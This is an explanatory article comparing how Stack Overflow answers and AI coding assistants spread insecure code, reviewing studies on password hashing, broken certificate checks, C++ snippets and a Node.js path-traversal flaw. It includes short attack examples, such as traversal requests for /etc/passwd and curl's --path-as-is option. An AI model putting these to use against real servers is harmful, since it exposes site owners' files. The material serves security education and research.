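# Do AI coding assistants spread insecure code the way copied forum answers did?

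## What is an insecure code pattern, and how do forums and assistants pass it on?

Programmers reuse a lot of code they did not write. Through the 2010s, one of the main places to find it was Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site launched in 2008. By June 2025 the site held more than 24 million questions and 36 million answers. The number of new questions per month had been falling for years by then, and in June 2026 it was more than 99% below its 2014 peak, partly because developers now ask AI coding assistants instead.

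Forums and assistants can both give a developer code that works but leaves an opening for an attacker. In the 2010s, researchers traced such code from Stack Overflow into released apps. The language models behind today's assistants learned partly from the same posts, so assistants might keep spreading insecure code, though they might reduce the problem if they suggest safer code than the forum did.

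On Stack Overflow, members answer each other's questions, often with a snippet, which is a short piece of code meant for reuse. Readers vote answers up or down, and each upvote earns the author ten reputation points. Members can comment under an answer, and those with enough reputation can edit other people's posts. The person who asked can also mark one answer as accepted. According to Meta Stack Exchange, the network's site for questions about itself, this shows which answer solved the problem or dealt with it most thoroughly. These features provide a fair amount of quality control, but most of it measures whether the code got someone's program running. A commenter may point out a security problem, but a developer who copies only the code won't copy that warning with it.

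Coding assistants use a language model to write code, and they come in three forms. A completion tool suggests the rest of a line or function as the developer types, and the developer accepts it with one keystroke. With a chat assistant, the developer describes the task in ordinary words, gets code with an explanation, and pastes in whatever looks useful. An agent takes a whole task and edits files, runs commands and tests its work over many steps, so the developer may first see the code as part of a large finished change.

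### Storing a password

An insecure code pattern is a recurring way of coding a task that works but leaves a known weakness. Password storage is a convenient example because secure and insecure versions are all a few lines long and all pass a basic test of whether they work.

When a user registers, a website derives a value from the password and stores it in a database. At login, it derives a value the same way from the password entered and checks whether the two match. Every method described below accepts the right password and rejects wrong ones, so testing the login page will never distinguish them. The choice of method matters only if someone steals a copy of the database.

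If a database stores passwords in plaintext, anyone who steals it can read them. This mistake is listed as *CWE-256* in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered public list of weakness types maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The entry also covers a tempting but false remedy, Base64, which rewrites data in printable characters. It turns "password" into "cGFzc3dvcmQ=", which looks scrambled, but anyone can reverse it because the encoding uses no secret. MITRE rates its effectiveness as "None".

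MD5 is a real improvement. It is a hash function, which turns any input into a value of fixed length (128 bits for MD5). There is no practical way to reverse it, so a thief has to guess, hashing one likely password after another and looking for a match. But MD5 is so fast that, as MITRE's *CWE-916* explains, an attacker with graphics processors or rented cloud machines can try enormous numbers of guesses in very little time. The same password also gives the same MD5 value on every site, so an attacker can compute a table of hashes for common passwords once and reuse it.

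Replacing MD5 with SHA-256, a newer and stronger hash, doesn't fix password storage, because SHA-256 is also fast and also gives the same output for the same password every time. The replacement does fix many other uses of MD5. Researchers long ago learned to construct two inputs with the same MD5 value, and nobody has managed that with SHA-256, but a password thief doesn't need two matching inputs.

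A salt fixes the second fault. It is a random value, different for each user, that the program mixes into the password before hashing and stores beside the result. The thief can then no longer use precomputed tables or test one guess against all users at once. But a salt hardly slows an attack on a single user, because the thief has stolen the salt too. MITRE's *CWE-759*, the entry for unsalted hashes, rates the effectiveness of adding a salt to a fast hash as only "Limited".

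bcrypt and Argon2 cure both. They are hash functions designed for passwords: each takes a salt, and each is slow on purpose, with a setting that lets the developer raise the cost as computers improve. Argon2 also needs a good deal of memory, which makes it expensive to run thousands of guesses side by side. libsodium's *Password hashing*, a manual page for a cryptographic library that uses the Argon2id variant, describes the aim as forcing significant effort for each password checked. Some invented figures show how much this matters. If a guess takes a millionth of a second, a list of a billion common passwords takes about 17 minutes. At a quarter of a second per guess, the same list on the same machine takes about eight years. (A user whose password is "password" is still in trouble, because that guess comes first.)

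In Python the weak version and the strong one are each a single line:

```
stored = hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()
stored = bcrypt.hashpw(password.encode(), bcrypt.gensalt())
```

*The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) grades password code from 0 to 7, using a scale from studies that predate AI assistants. Code earns one point each for hashing the password at all, using a salt, producing a hash of at least 160 bits, running enough rounds of hashing, using a memory-intensive function, generating the salt randomly, and making the salt at least 32 bits long. The scores below are based on these rules and assume that any salt is random and long enough.

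| Method | What a thief with the database does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext | Reads the password | 0 |
| Base64 | Decodes it | 0 |
| MD5, no salt | Looks it up in a table, or guesses fast | 1 |
| SHA-256, no salt | The same | 2 |
| SHA-256 with salt | Guesses fast, one user at a time | 5 |
| bcrypt (at least 1,024 rounds) | Guesses slowly, one user at a time | 6 |
| Argon2 | Guesses slowly, with a lot of memory for each guess | 7 |

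Yardim and colleagues treat 6 as the industry standard and 7 as the academic one. The scale counts features, and the amount of work each point adds for an attacker varies widely. Salted SHA-256 scores only one point below bcrypt, but in the example above, cracking takes minutes with SHA-256 and years with bcrypt.

Even careful reference works contain snippets that nobody should copy. The "good code" example in MITRE's entry on unsalted hashes adds a salt to MD5, but the salt is a fixed piece of text, the same for every user, contrary to the entry's own advice. A note below the example warns that MD5 is no longer secure. A developer who copies the example without reading the rest of the page will miss both the advice and the warning, and end up with insecure code.

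### How researchers decide that code is insecure

Researchers use CWE numbers to specify which weakness they mean. Unsalted hashing is CWE-759. Path traversal, in which a visitor supplies a file name such as "../../secrets" to reach files outside the intended folder, is CWE-22. A CWE number identifies a type of flaw, whereas a particular flaw in a particular product gets a CVE number once it is public, according to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) glossary entry *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*. Version 5.0 of the list, released on October 28, 2026, has 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026).

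These weaknesses overlap by design. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) describes four levels, from most abstract to most specific: Pillar, Class, Base and Variant. CWE-759 is a Variant of CWE-916 (password hashing with too little computational effort), which falls under CWE-328 (weak hash), so the MD5 line above fits all three. Two research teams can file the same flaw under different numbers, so their counts for a given CWE may differ even when they agree about the code.

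The easiest way to check whether code has the weakness is static analysis, in which a program reads the code without running it. MITRE's *CWE-261*, the entry for weak encodings such as Base64, outlines the usual technique. The tool models how data and control move through the code, then searches for risky paths from a "source", where input enters, to a "sink", where the data reaches something outside, such as the operating system. This scales to millions of files, but a rule that flags every use of MD5 will flag a program that only uses it to spot duplicate photographs, and the tool will miss any flaw it has no rule for. MITRE says such tools can find "some instances" of the weakness. Forum code can be harder to analyse because Stack Overflow snippets are often incomplete or faulty, as Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues noted in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), and an analyser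 that needs a complete program may fail on them.

In expert labelling, people judge the code instead of a tool. Fischer and colleagues had two reviewers inspect each snippet, with a third to settle conflicts. Experts can take context into account. For example, the team accepted one common encryption mode in general but called it insecure between a client and a server, where a known attack works. However, the results depend on the labelling rules, and theirs were deliberately conservative. A snippet that left the choice of algorithm or key size to the developer counted as secure, and so did a login credential hashed with anything stronger than SHA-1. Unsalted SHA-256 counts as secure under these rules but scores 2 out of 7 with Yardim and colleagues. Neither team made a mistake, but they used different criteria, so comparing their percentages means comparing the criteria as much as the code.

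The most convincing evidence that code is insecure is a working exploit. The researcher runs the code, attacks it, for instance by requesting "../../secrets", and checks whether the file comes back. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the code is secure, because the researcher may have tried the wrong attack, or the code may be too broken to serve any files. A sensible study therefore also checks that the code works. The method requires code that runs, and it suits some weaknesses better than others. A password hash, for example, has no quick pass-or-fail attack, because its strength depends on how much computation each guess takes.

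Errors like these distort the comparison less when a researcher judges forum code and assistant code by the same method, but they may not cancel out. A tool that works poorly on fragments will miss more flaws in forum snippets than in the complete files an agent writes, which will make the forum look safer than it was.

### From the first suggestion to released software

Suppose someone asks on Stack Overflow in 2010 how to store passwords in Python, and another member posts the MD5 line. It runs, so readers vote it up. Years later, a developer with the same problem finds the page through a search engine, copies the line, changes a variable name and ships the product. Every copy comes from one public page, which anyone can criticise. If a member edits the answer to use bcrypt, later visitors get the better line, but the earlier copies don't change.

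To build an assistant, a company gathers public code and text, including forum posts and the projects that copied from them, and trains a model to predict what comes next. When a developer asks for a registration page, the model generates new code rather than looking up the old forum answer. The code already fits the project's own names and files, and two people who make the same request may get different code. The developer accepts it, or an agent writes it into the project, runs the login test and moves on when the test passes. No stranger has voted or commented on this particular answer, and there is no public page to correct. But the company can change the model, which changes the next suggestion for all its users at once.

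Comparing the two routes takes more than the share of bad suggestions. A simple product gives the number of insecure instances that a source leaves in released software:

$$N = T \times u \times p \times a \times s$$

*T* is the number of security-relevant tasks that developers carry out; *u* is the share of those tasks for which they use the source; *p* is the chance that its suggestion is insecure; *a* is the chance that the developer or agent accepts an insecure suggestion with the flaw intact, even if they rename a variable; and *s* is the chance that the flaw then survives review. *T* is hard to measure. Fischer and colleagues counted a snippet as security-related if it used certain security libraries, but they acknowledged that this also catches hashes with no security purpose.

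Assistants amplify the problem if *N* is larger for them than it was for the forum, and dampen it if *N* is smaller. Suppose, using made-up values, that developers have a million tasks. They consult the forum for 30% of them, 40% of its suggestions are insecure, they accept half of those unchanged, and reviewers miss 80% of the resulting flaws. That leaves 48,000 insecure instances. Now suppose only 20% of an assistant's suggestions are insecure, but developers use it for 80% of the tasks and accept 70% of its insecure suggestions unchanged. With the same review, 89,600 insecure instances remain, so the assistant amplifies the problem even though its suggestions are insecure half as often. Its rate of insecure suggestions would have to fall to about 11% to match the forum's total. This comparison holds *T* fixed, although a tool that makes programming easier probably leads people to write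 more software.

The product doesn't account for whether instances share the same flaw or how long they stay in the code. Ten thousand copies of the same MD5 line and ten thousand unrelated flaws give the same *N*, but an attacker can use one method against all the copies, and a defender can find them all with one search rule. A thousand flaws that developers fix within a week expose users for at most 1,000 flaw-weeks in total, while the same flaws left in place for five years expose them for 260,000.

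## How much insecure forum code reached released software?

Fischer and colleagues made the largest count of forum code in released software, searching 1.3 million Android apps for security-related snippets from Stack Overflow. They found such snippets in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet. Both figures depend on how the team recognised forum code in finished apps, and one snippet accounts for most of the total.

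### From forum post to compiled app

The team downloaded all Stack Overflow posts up to March 2016 and kept the 818,572 questions and 1,165,350 answers tagged "android". They then searched these for snippets that call security libraries. Different libraries use the same names, and snippets often omit the lines that specify which library is meant, so the team used a program that works this out from the surrounding code. They found 4,019 such snippets, about 62% of them in questions.

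The team's reviewers labelled 420 of the 1,360 distinct snippets from answers as insecure. The team then trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to the whole collection. The classifier is based only on which words and symbols occur in a snippet, not on what the code does. In its best test run, on 272 snippets with known labels, it correctly flagged 65 of the 84 insecure ones and wrongly flagged 7 of the 188 secure ones. Altogether, about 30% of the distinct snippets were classed as insecure, and the share was nearly the same for questions and answers.

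Apps on Google Play are compiled, so they no longer contain the text that a developer typed. To compare them with forum snippets, the team translated both into a common intermediate form, though about a quarter of the snippets were too broken or incomplete to translate. For each method (a named block of code), they built a graph showing which instructions use the results of others. Reordering independent lines or inserting unrelated ones hardly affects the graph. The team counted an app as containing a snippet if the graphs were at least 91% similar and the calls to security libraries, class structure and constants, such as a key length or a password written into the code, were the same.

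The team searched 1,305,820 free apps this way. It matched 200,672 of them to a security-related snippet and 196,403 to an insecure one, including 4,243 finance apps and 2,000 medical apps. The table breaks the matches down by purpose, and an app can appear in more than one row.

| What the matched code is for | Apps with an insecure match | Apps with a secure match |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connections to a server | 183,268 | 441 |
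| Encryption with a shared secret key | 21,239 | 19,452 |
| Random numbers | 8,228 | 4,100 |
| Public-key encryption | 114 | 698 |
| Hashing | 14 | 4,012 |
| Digital signatures | 0 | 15 |

Insecure connections are by far the most common problem. Shared-key encryption has similar numbers of secure and insecure matches. Nearly all the hashing matches are secure, partly because the team's rules for hashes were lenient.

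### Did the developers copy it?

When an app opens an encrypted connection, the server sends a certificate to prove its identity. In Java, an object called a TrustManager checks the certificate and raises an error if it is invalid. A developer who keeps getting errors, perhaps because a test server uses a self-signed certificate, can replace the TrustManager with one whose methods are empty. Empty methods never raise an error, so the app accepts any certificate, including one from an attacker intercepting the connection.

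Fischer and colleagues matched one empty TrustManager snippet to 180,388 apps. All the other insecure snippets together matched 43,941 apps, or 3.4% of all the apps examined. The empty TrustManager was therefore the only insecure snippet found in about 152,000 apps, or 78% of those with an insecure match.

The evidence of copying is also weakest for this snippet. Empty methods contain no instructions, calls or constants, so the usual matching procedure had nothing to compare. The team instead looked for empty methods named `checkClientTrusted`, `checkServerTrusted` and `getAcceptedIssuers`. But Java requires these names in a TrustManager of this type, so a developer who wrote an empty one without ever visiting Stack Overflow, or copied it from a blog, would produce the same match. The rule is a good way to find the flaw, but a match is almost no evidence of where the code came from. Even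 one TrustManager that didn't come from Stack Overflow could add a thousand apps to the count if it were in a library they all used.

Another reason for doubt is that Fischer and colleagues matched 198,347 apps to a snippet from a question and only 40,786 to one from an answer. People who visit a forum for a solution would presumably copy the answers, and the team assumed this when it chose answers for its training set. Code in a question is often code the person asking already had, so some of these matches may come from a third source that both the app's developer and the forum member had used, or from developers who posted their own app's code.

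The team gave several reasons to think the code was copied. Stack Overflow was the most popular site of its kind, and developers in a laboratory study relied on it heavily. The insecure snippets that matched the most apps also had more views. Among answers, the top quarter by number of matching apps averaged 11,915 views, compared with 7,805 for the bottom quarter. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a common programming task attracts many readers and also leads many people to write similar code independently. In the published paper, the team called the snippets "very likely copied" and acknowledged they could not be certain.

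A match is stronger evidence of copying when the code is distinctive. The most common insecure encryption snippet, which matched 18,000 apps, uses the AES cipher in a mode that encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks produce identical output and reveal patterns in the data. Java uses this mode by default if the developer writes only "AES", and a working example can take fewer than five lines, so many developers could have written it without copying. The random-number matches are probably better evidence. All the snippets that the reviewers labelled insecure in this group start the generator from fixed text, such as "this is a key", and a match required the same constants. Two developers are unlikely to invent the same phrase, though both could have taken it from the same tutorial.

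The 15% figure is therefore best read as the share of apps containing an insecure pattern that also appears on Stack Overflow. The share whose developers copied the pattern from there is lower, possibly much lower.

### C++ code with a link to its source

Some developers credit a Stack Overflow answer by pasting its link into their code. *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (Verdi, Sami and colleagues, 2019) used these links to trace code into projects on GitHub, a site that hosts open-source software. Its data came from SOTorrent, a public dataset that records every version of each Stack Overflow post and the GitHub files that link to it.

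The researchers took the C++ answers that at least one GitHub file linked to and extracted 72,483 snippets from every version of those 1,325 answers up to September 2018. Removing exact duplicates left 2,056 snippets. Three master's students trained in secure C++ read them all and flagged 498 as possibly vulnerable. After a second round, in which the reviewers also read the question, the comments and the edit history, 99 snippets from 69 answers were still flagged.

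That is 4.8% of the distinct snippets, far below the 30% for Android. The two rates aren't comparable, though, because Verdi and colleagues looked at C++ code of every kind, while Fischer and colleagues looked only at code that calls security libraries. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, despite 868 hours of work. Before discussion, the three reviewers' agreement was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled their disagreements through a group discussion and a majority vote.

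The most frequent labels were bad coding practices, missing checks for unusual conditions, and missing checks on input. One example, from an accepted answer with more than 174,000 views, is a short function that generates a random string. It never gives the random-number generator a new starting value, so the program can produce the same "random" strings every time it runs. It also sometimes picks the invisible character that marks the end of a piece of text, which cuts the string short. Neither fault may matter much if a developer only needs names for temporary files, but the first is serious if the strings are passwords.

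Verdi and colleagues found 2,859 GitHub files that link to one of the 69 answers. A link doesn't establish which version of the answer the developer used, or whether they took the flawed lines at all, so the results don't support the claim in the abstract that 2,859 projects reused the 99 snippets. When the team searched the files for sequences of words typical of the flawed code, they found only 287 that might contain it. They report that the search was 79% accurate on 296 files they checked by hand, but this figure is hard to rely on because their results for two search methods on those files imply different numbers of flawed files, 252 and 76.

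The count also misses code that people copied without a link. In a survey by Baltes and Diehl that the paper cites, about half of the respondents gave no credit. So the C++ count is low, with fairly good evidence that the code came from the forum, while the Android count is very high, with poor evidence of where the code came from.

### Copies that nobody updates

Of the 287 C++ files, 253 still had the flaw when Verdi and colleagues checked them. Tools can alert developers to new versions of the published libraries their project uses. A pasted snippet has no version number and no connection to the page it came from, so the project's developers may never learn of a correction there.

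Jallow, Schilling and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution on Open-Source Software*, examined how often projects miss such corrections. They took 1.5 million Stack Overflow snippets in Java, JavaScript, Python and C that members had edited at least once, and searched for every version of them in 11,479 popular GitHub projects, whether or not the project code linked to Stack Overflow. When project code resembled several snippets, they discarded any newer than the project code and used further rules to choose the most likely source. They tested these rules on 315 pieces of code whose developers had linked to an answer, with the links hidden from the program. The program chose the linked answer in 304 cases.

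The team ended up with 4,755 reused snippet versions in 2,824 projects. About half (2,405) were out of date because someone had since edited the snippet on Stack Overflow. The team then searched the project files' histories for copies that developers had later updated to match the forum, but found none.

Most of these missed edits had nothing to do with security. The team searched comments and edit notes for security-related words and checked the results by hand. They found 26 posts with fixes for vulnerabilities or other bugs that 43 projects had missed, or 2% of the 2,109 projects with outdated code. This is probably an undercount, since the team could only find flaws that someone on Stack Overflow had mentioned. Other GitHub users had copied each affected project an average of 1,085 times, and those copies may contain the flaw too. The finding that half was out of date can't be generalized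 to all forum code, because the sample left out snippets that nobody had ever edited.

In January 2012, for example, a developer copied insecure code from a forum answer into Apache Lucene-Solr, a widely used search engine. The code handled XML, a text format for data. A forum member had posted the answer in 2009, and the developer used a version edited in 2011. Almost a decade after that edit, a commenter pointed out that an attacker could write an XML file that makes the program disclose confidential data or send requests to other servers. A member fixed the answer in March 2021.

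Delays like this are typical. In 17 of the 29 cases that the team could date, the developer added the code before anyone had commented on the flaw, so there was no warning to see. The comment came almost three years later on average. In the other 12 cases, the comment had already been there for more than a year on average. Of the 43 projects, 13 credited the source with a link to the answer but still missed the fix.

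### The same studies on newer posts

Forum members can correct answers, but they rarely correct insecure encryption code. In *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Jallow and Bugiel (2025) repeated earlier studies on newer data to see whether the results still held. They could not fully repeat the Android study because its classifier was not available and some of its other tools no longer worked. Instead, they traced 2,370 of the original 4,019 snippets back to their posts and followed them until September 2023, as described in the paper's extended version. Fischer and colleagues had labelled 687 of these snippets insecure, and forum members had fixed nine of those in seven years. Meanwhile, members had posted 24,767 more answers on encryption and related topics in Java and Android.

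Jallow and Bugiel repeated six studies, including two by Fischer's team, and four gave significantly different results. In one of the four, Rahman and colleagues took questions that Python files on GitHub linked to and searched the answers for functions that programmers often use insecurely. In the 2018 data, 18.1% of the questions had at least one insecure answer. When Jallow and Bugiel ran the same analysis code on 2022 data, the figure was 4.9%. For accepted answers, it fell from 9.8% to 2.2%.

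A change in the sample may explain some of this apparently large improvement. The number of answers that met the study's conditions rose from 44,966 to 72,202, while the number of snippets fell by more than half. The trend also varied by type of flaw. Snippets open to code injection, which lets an attacker run their own commands through the program, more than doubled from 2,319 to 5,734, while those with insecure connections fell from 624 to 276.

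For C and C++, by contrast, the number of snippets found to have weaknesses rose. Zhang and colleagues found 11,748 in the 2018 data, and Jallow and Bugiel found 30,254 in the 2022 data. Over the same period, the total number of C and C++ snippets of at least five lines grew by only 30%. But Jallow and Bugiel also used a newer version of the static analysis tool and a different way of recognising C and C++ code, so part of the increase may come from better detection.

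A third study, by Hong and colleagues, had presented a tool that identifies insecure posts from their edit history. In the original tests, 91% of the posts it flagged really were insecure, and in the repeat only 11% were. Jallow and Bugiel blame changes in the forum's code, but when they ran the tool on the original data, it flagged more than twice as many posts as Hong and colleagues had reported. The two versions of the tool may simply not have been doing the same thing. (The fourth study mostly counted style errors in JavaScript, which have little to do with security.)

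The rate of insecure code on Stack Overflow varies with the programming language, the year of the data, and the method of checking, so there is no single figure to compare with the rate for AI assistants.

### Exploitable flaws and the missing comparison

These studies show that insecure patterns found on Stack Overflow were common in released software, that broken certificate checks were the main type on Android, and that developers seldom updated code they had copied. It is less clear how many of the flaws attackers could have exploited. Fischer and colleagues judged this from the type of flaw. They considered the empty TrustManager a high risk because earlier work had shown that attackers could exploit such code in real apps. The damage, however, depends on what the app sends over the connection.

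The doubt is greater for C++. Verdi and colleagues describe their most frequent category, bad coding practices, as weaknesses that are not vulnerabilities in themselves. They reported 174 issues to GitHub projects and got 15 replies. None of the respondents disputed the flaw, but only two said they had fixed it. Eight left the code unchanged because they said it would never be exposed online and nobody could exploit it. Verdi and colleagues call this a dangerous assumption, because someone may later reuse the code in a program that is exposed. That risk is real, but the developers may still have been right that nobody could exploit the flaw in their own programs.

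Jallow and colleagues had far more success. They contacted the 43 projects that had missed a fix, and 33 corrected the code. These were popular projects, and the team had checked each fix by hand, so the reports may have been more relevant. But a maintainer's decision to fix code doesn't prove that an attacker could have exploited it.

The counts also can't show how much difference the forum made. Without Stack Overflow, some developers would have found the same empty TrustManager on a blog or written it themselves to get rid of an error message. Others would have read the official documentation and perhaps done better. In a laboratory study of 54 developers, Acar and colleagues found that those who used Stack Overflow wrote code that was more likely to work but less secure than those who used the official documentation. This suggests that the forum did make some code less secure. But the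 researchers assigned the sources, and outside the laboratory a developer whose code doesn't work after an hour with the documentation will probably look elsewhere.

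## Do models reproduce the flawed code that forums spread?

A flaw that spread through the forum may reach developers again through an assistant trained on the same code. In *Eradicating the Unseen*, Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues (2025) traced one flaw from a code-sharing page in 2010 to Stack Overflow, programming courses and GitHub, then tested whether chatbots would write it too. The chatbots did so most of the time, though the study can't show where they got it.

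### A file server that leaves its folder

The flaw is a path traversal (CWE-22) in web servers written for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. A simple file server takes the path that a visitor requests, adds it to the name of a public folder, and sends back the file it finds there. Three lines do most of the work:

```
const requested = url.parse(request.url).pathname;
const file = path.join("/home/myapp/public", requested);
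response.end(fs.readFileSync(file));
```

If a visitor requests `/logo.png`, the server reads `/home/myapp/public/logo.png`. But in a file path, `..` means "the folder above", and `path.join` resolves each `..` after joining the two parts. A request for `/../../../etc/passwd` therefore climbs out of `public`, `myapp` and `home`, and the server sends back `/etc/passwd`, the list of user accounts on a Unix-like machine. An attacker can also request more revealing files, such as `/proc/self/environ`, which holds the program's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and keys.

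One extra line prevents this, either by refusing any request that contains two dots or by checking that the final path is still inside the public folder. But the server delivers every page and picture correctly without that line, so a developer who only tests whether the site works won't notice that it's missing.

### From a Gist to 1,756 projects

The oldest copy that Akhoundali and colleagues found was posted in 2010 on Gist, GitHub's service for sharing short pieces of code. It collected 543 stars, and other users made 204 copies. In 2015 the same code appeared in a document by Mozilla's developer community, which fixed the flaw in 2022. Late in 2015 the code reached a Stack Overflow answer, apparently on a page with more than 758,000 views. Members edited the answer several times without removing the flaw. In 2016 the code appeared under another question, and several Node.js courses also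 taught it.

Some readers noticed the flaw. A commenter on the Gist wrote in 2012 that the code was vulnerable. Another raised the same concern in 2014, but someone else tested the code and declared it safe. In 2018 a third person repeated the warning, and another developer replied that this person had misunderstood. On Stack Overflow, a developer suspected the flaw but couldn't confirm it, and the code stayed as it was.

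Akhoundali and colleagues believe that people's testing tools misled them. Suppose a developer types `http://localhost:8080/../../../etc/passwd` into a browser. The browser resolves the `..` steps before it sends the request, so the server receives only `/etc/passwd`, looks for `/home/myapp/public/etc/passwd`, and finds nothing. The command-line tool curl does the same unless the user adds the option `--path-as-is`. Attackers can add that option or write a program that sends the path unchanged. The commenters were right, but their claim appeared false to anyone who tested it in the usual way, and nobody posted a working attack that would have proved it.

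To see how far the flaw had spread, the team searched GitHub for words typical of such a server and found 41,870 files in 40,546 projects. Static analysis flagged 8,397 of the files. The team could start 4,489 of the flagged programs, each in an isolated container, and requested a file of random text placed outside the program's folder. Of these, 1,756 programs returned the text.

Because each case is a working exploit, false alarms are very unlikely. The true number is probably higher, since GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results per query and the team could only partly work around this limit. The team also manually started 30 popular programs that had failed to start automatically, and 9 of them were vulnerable. However, a few maintainers replied that they used the server only for development or testing.

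However, a successful attack doesn't show where the code came from, and the team did not trace each of the 1,756 programs to a source. Joining a folder name to the requested path is an obvious way to write a file server, so some developers must have arrived at it on their own, as with the empty TrustManager on Android. The number of vulnerable files added each year grew until 2017, soon after the forum answers appeared, and began growing again in 2019, when a popular free course came out. Copying would produce this pattern, but GitHub as a whole was growing too.

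### What the chatbots wrote

The team then asked each of eight chatbots ten times for a file server that used no third-party libraries, and attacked the resulting code. (They counted different settings of the same product as separate chatbots.) Of the 80 servers, 76 (95%) were vulnerable. When the team asked in the same conversation for a secure version, 42 of the 80 (52.5%) were still vulnerable. In separate conversations they asked for a secure server from the start, and 56 of 80 (70%) were vulnerable. GPT-3.5 and one setting of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot never produced a secure server.

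These rates come from one task and from chatbots that are now several generations old. The request also ruled out libraries, whereas many developers would use a ready-made file server, which typically includes the missing check. The 95% rate is therefore probably higher than the rate in ordinary use.

The test also can't show what the chatbots learned from. Akhoundali and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the GitHub projects or the forum posts and courses had more influence. They go too far when they say the pattern "contaminated" the models, because they had no access to the training data. A model could leave out the check without ever having seen this Gist or its copies, just as a developer could.

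Nobody appears to have repeated the Node.js test on models from 2025 or 2026. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (Rashidi, 2026) reports the closest test, a small one in Python that asked open-weight models (ones anyone can download) for a program that serves a file by name from a folder. Of the 12 answers, 8 joined the path safely and 5 contained a pattern that Rashidi had marked as a traversal risk, so at least one answer counted as both. Rashidi searched the code for telltale text but never ran it, so it isn't clear how many of the 12 an attacker could exploit. The flaw was probably still around in mid-2026, at least in these models, but 12 answers are far too few to estimate a rate.

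### Why training favours the common version

A language model generates code one token (a short piece of text) at a time. In the main stage of training, the developer adjusts the model to give a higher probability to whichever token actually came next in the training text. Suppose the training data contain many unfinished password functions, and a fraction *f* of them continue with MD5 while the rest continue with bcrypt. If the model gives MD5 a probability of *q*, the average penalty in training is

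$$L(q) = -f \log q - (1-f)\log(1-q)$$

This formula has no term for security, and its value is smallest when *q* = *f*, so a perfectly trained model would give MD5 the same share that programmers in the training data gave it.

The method of choosing a continuation can then exaggerate the majority. If 70% of the examples use MD5 and the assistant always takes the most probable continuation, it will suggest MD5 every time. Many assistants instead choose at random, with a setting called temperature (*T*) that changes the chance of MD5 to

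$$p = \frac{q^{1/T}}{q^{1/T} + (1-q)^{1/T}}$$

With *q* = 0.7, the chance of MD5 is 70% at a temperature of 1 and 84% at 0.5. Lowering the temperature improves security when most of the examples are secure. If only 30% use MD5, the chance falls to 16% at a temperature of 0.5, and to zero if the assistant always takes the most probable continuation.

Copying matters even after someone corrects the original forum answer. Each project that pasted the answer is another training example, unless the model's developer removes it as a duplicate, so editing the answer changes only one example among many. Training data can also preserve old versions of projects that have since fixed their code. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) examined The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. Even in a cleaned version of the collection, 19,944 files had newer versions that fixed a publicly known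 vulnerability.

In real assistants, the relevant frequency depends on everything that comes before the gap, so a model may continue an old-fashioned file with MD5 and a modern one with bcrypt. Companies also train models further on instructions, ratings and tests, which moves the probabilities away from the raw frequencies.

Recent models still show signs of a frequency effect. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) tested ten models and found that at least nine often specified the same vulnerable versions of three popular Python libraries. The paper's explanation is that versions released years before a model's training appear in far more of the data. That fits requests 2.31.0, released in 2023, but not Django 6.0.1, because the 6.0 series only came out in December 2025.

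*Broken by Default* (2026) offers a similar explanation for a flaw in C. Programs often calculate how much memory to reserve without checking whether the result is too large for the computer to represent. Public C code mostly lacks this check, and the models consistently left it out. But omitting the check also shortens the code, so the match doesn't prove that the models learned the omission from public code.

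### Mistakes that programmers had already fixed

Some researchers have tested models on code where a programmer made a mistake and someone later fixed it. Both versions are usually public, so a model may have learned either. *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (Asare, Nagappan and Asokan, 2022) tested GitHub Copilot, an early completion tool, on 153 such mistakes, all security vulnerabilities from C and C++ projects. The researchers deleted the flawed lines and everything after them, then let Copilot continue the code. Copilot produced the same vulnerability in 51 cases (33.3%), the fix in 39 (25.5%), and something else in 63 (41.2%).

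Asare and colleagues conclude that Copilot is not as bad as human developers, but their sample can't support this because it contains only cases where a human had written the vulnerability, which makes the human failure rate 100% by design. They also did not check whether the 63 other suggestions had flaws of their own.

The study is more useful as evidence of what Copilot had learned. In 66 of the 153 cases, its suggestion matched either the flawed or the fixed code exactly. Asare and colleagues doubt that copying from the training data fully explains this, because GitHub had reported that only about 1% of suggestions contained long copied passages. But that figure describes ordinary use, and in this test the team gave Copilot the exact beginning of a public file, which is when copying is most likely. GitHub had not published the training data, so the team couldn't check whether the matches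 were copied.

Copilot produced the fix for 15.7% of the 51 vulnerabilities published in 2017 and 40.6% of the 32 published in 2019, while it repeated about a third of the vulnerabilities in both years. If only the number of copies mattered, Copilot should have produced the older fixes more often, because they had had longer to spread. Both samples are small, however.

*Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger test on 16,899 Java bugs, each confined to a single statement. The researchers did not select the bugs for their effect on security. Codex, the model then behind Copilot, reproduced the known bug 4,452 times and the known fix 2,267 times. Models from two other families produced 1.3 to 2.1 times as many bugs as fixes. Programmers had fixed all the bugs by February 2019, and Codex's training data ran to 2020 or later, so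 it probably included many of the corrected files.

As in the Copilot study, the sample contains only statements that a programmer had got wrong, and models may be prone to the same mistakes as people. The result therefore doesn't show that Codex wrote two bugs for every correct statement in general.

The bugs that Codex repeated had also lasted longer, with a median of 265 commits (saved sets of changes) before someone fixed them, compared with 106 for the bugs where Codex wrote the fix. A long-lived bug has more time to spread into copies of the project, which would give the model more examples of it. But a bug that looks normal is also easy for reviewers to miss and for a model to generate, so the number of examples may not be why Codex repeated these bugs.

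Codex had often learned enough to write the correct version but didn't produce it. Jesse and colleagues inserted an automatically generated comment before the gap. When they generated the comment from the correct code, the number of fixes rose from 2,267 to 5,149. Those comments may have revealed the fix, but even comments generated from the buggy code raised the number to 3,880. Repeated bugs also increased, to 5,329 with comments from the correct code and 6,072 with comments from the buggy code, because Codex matched one of the two known versions far more often when given a comment.

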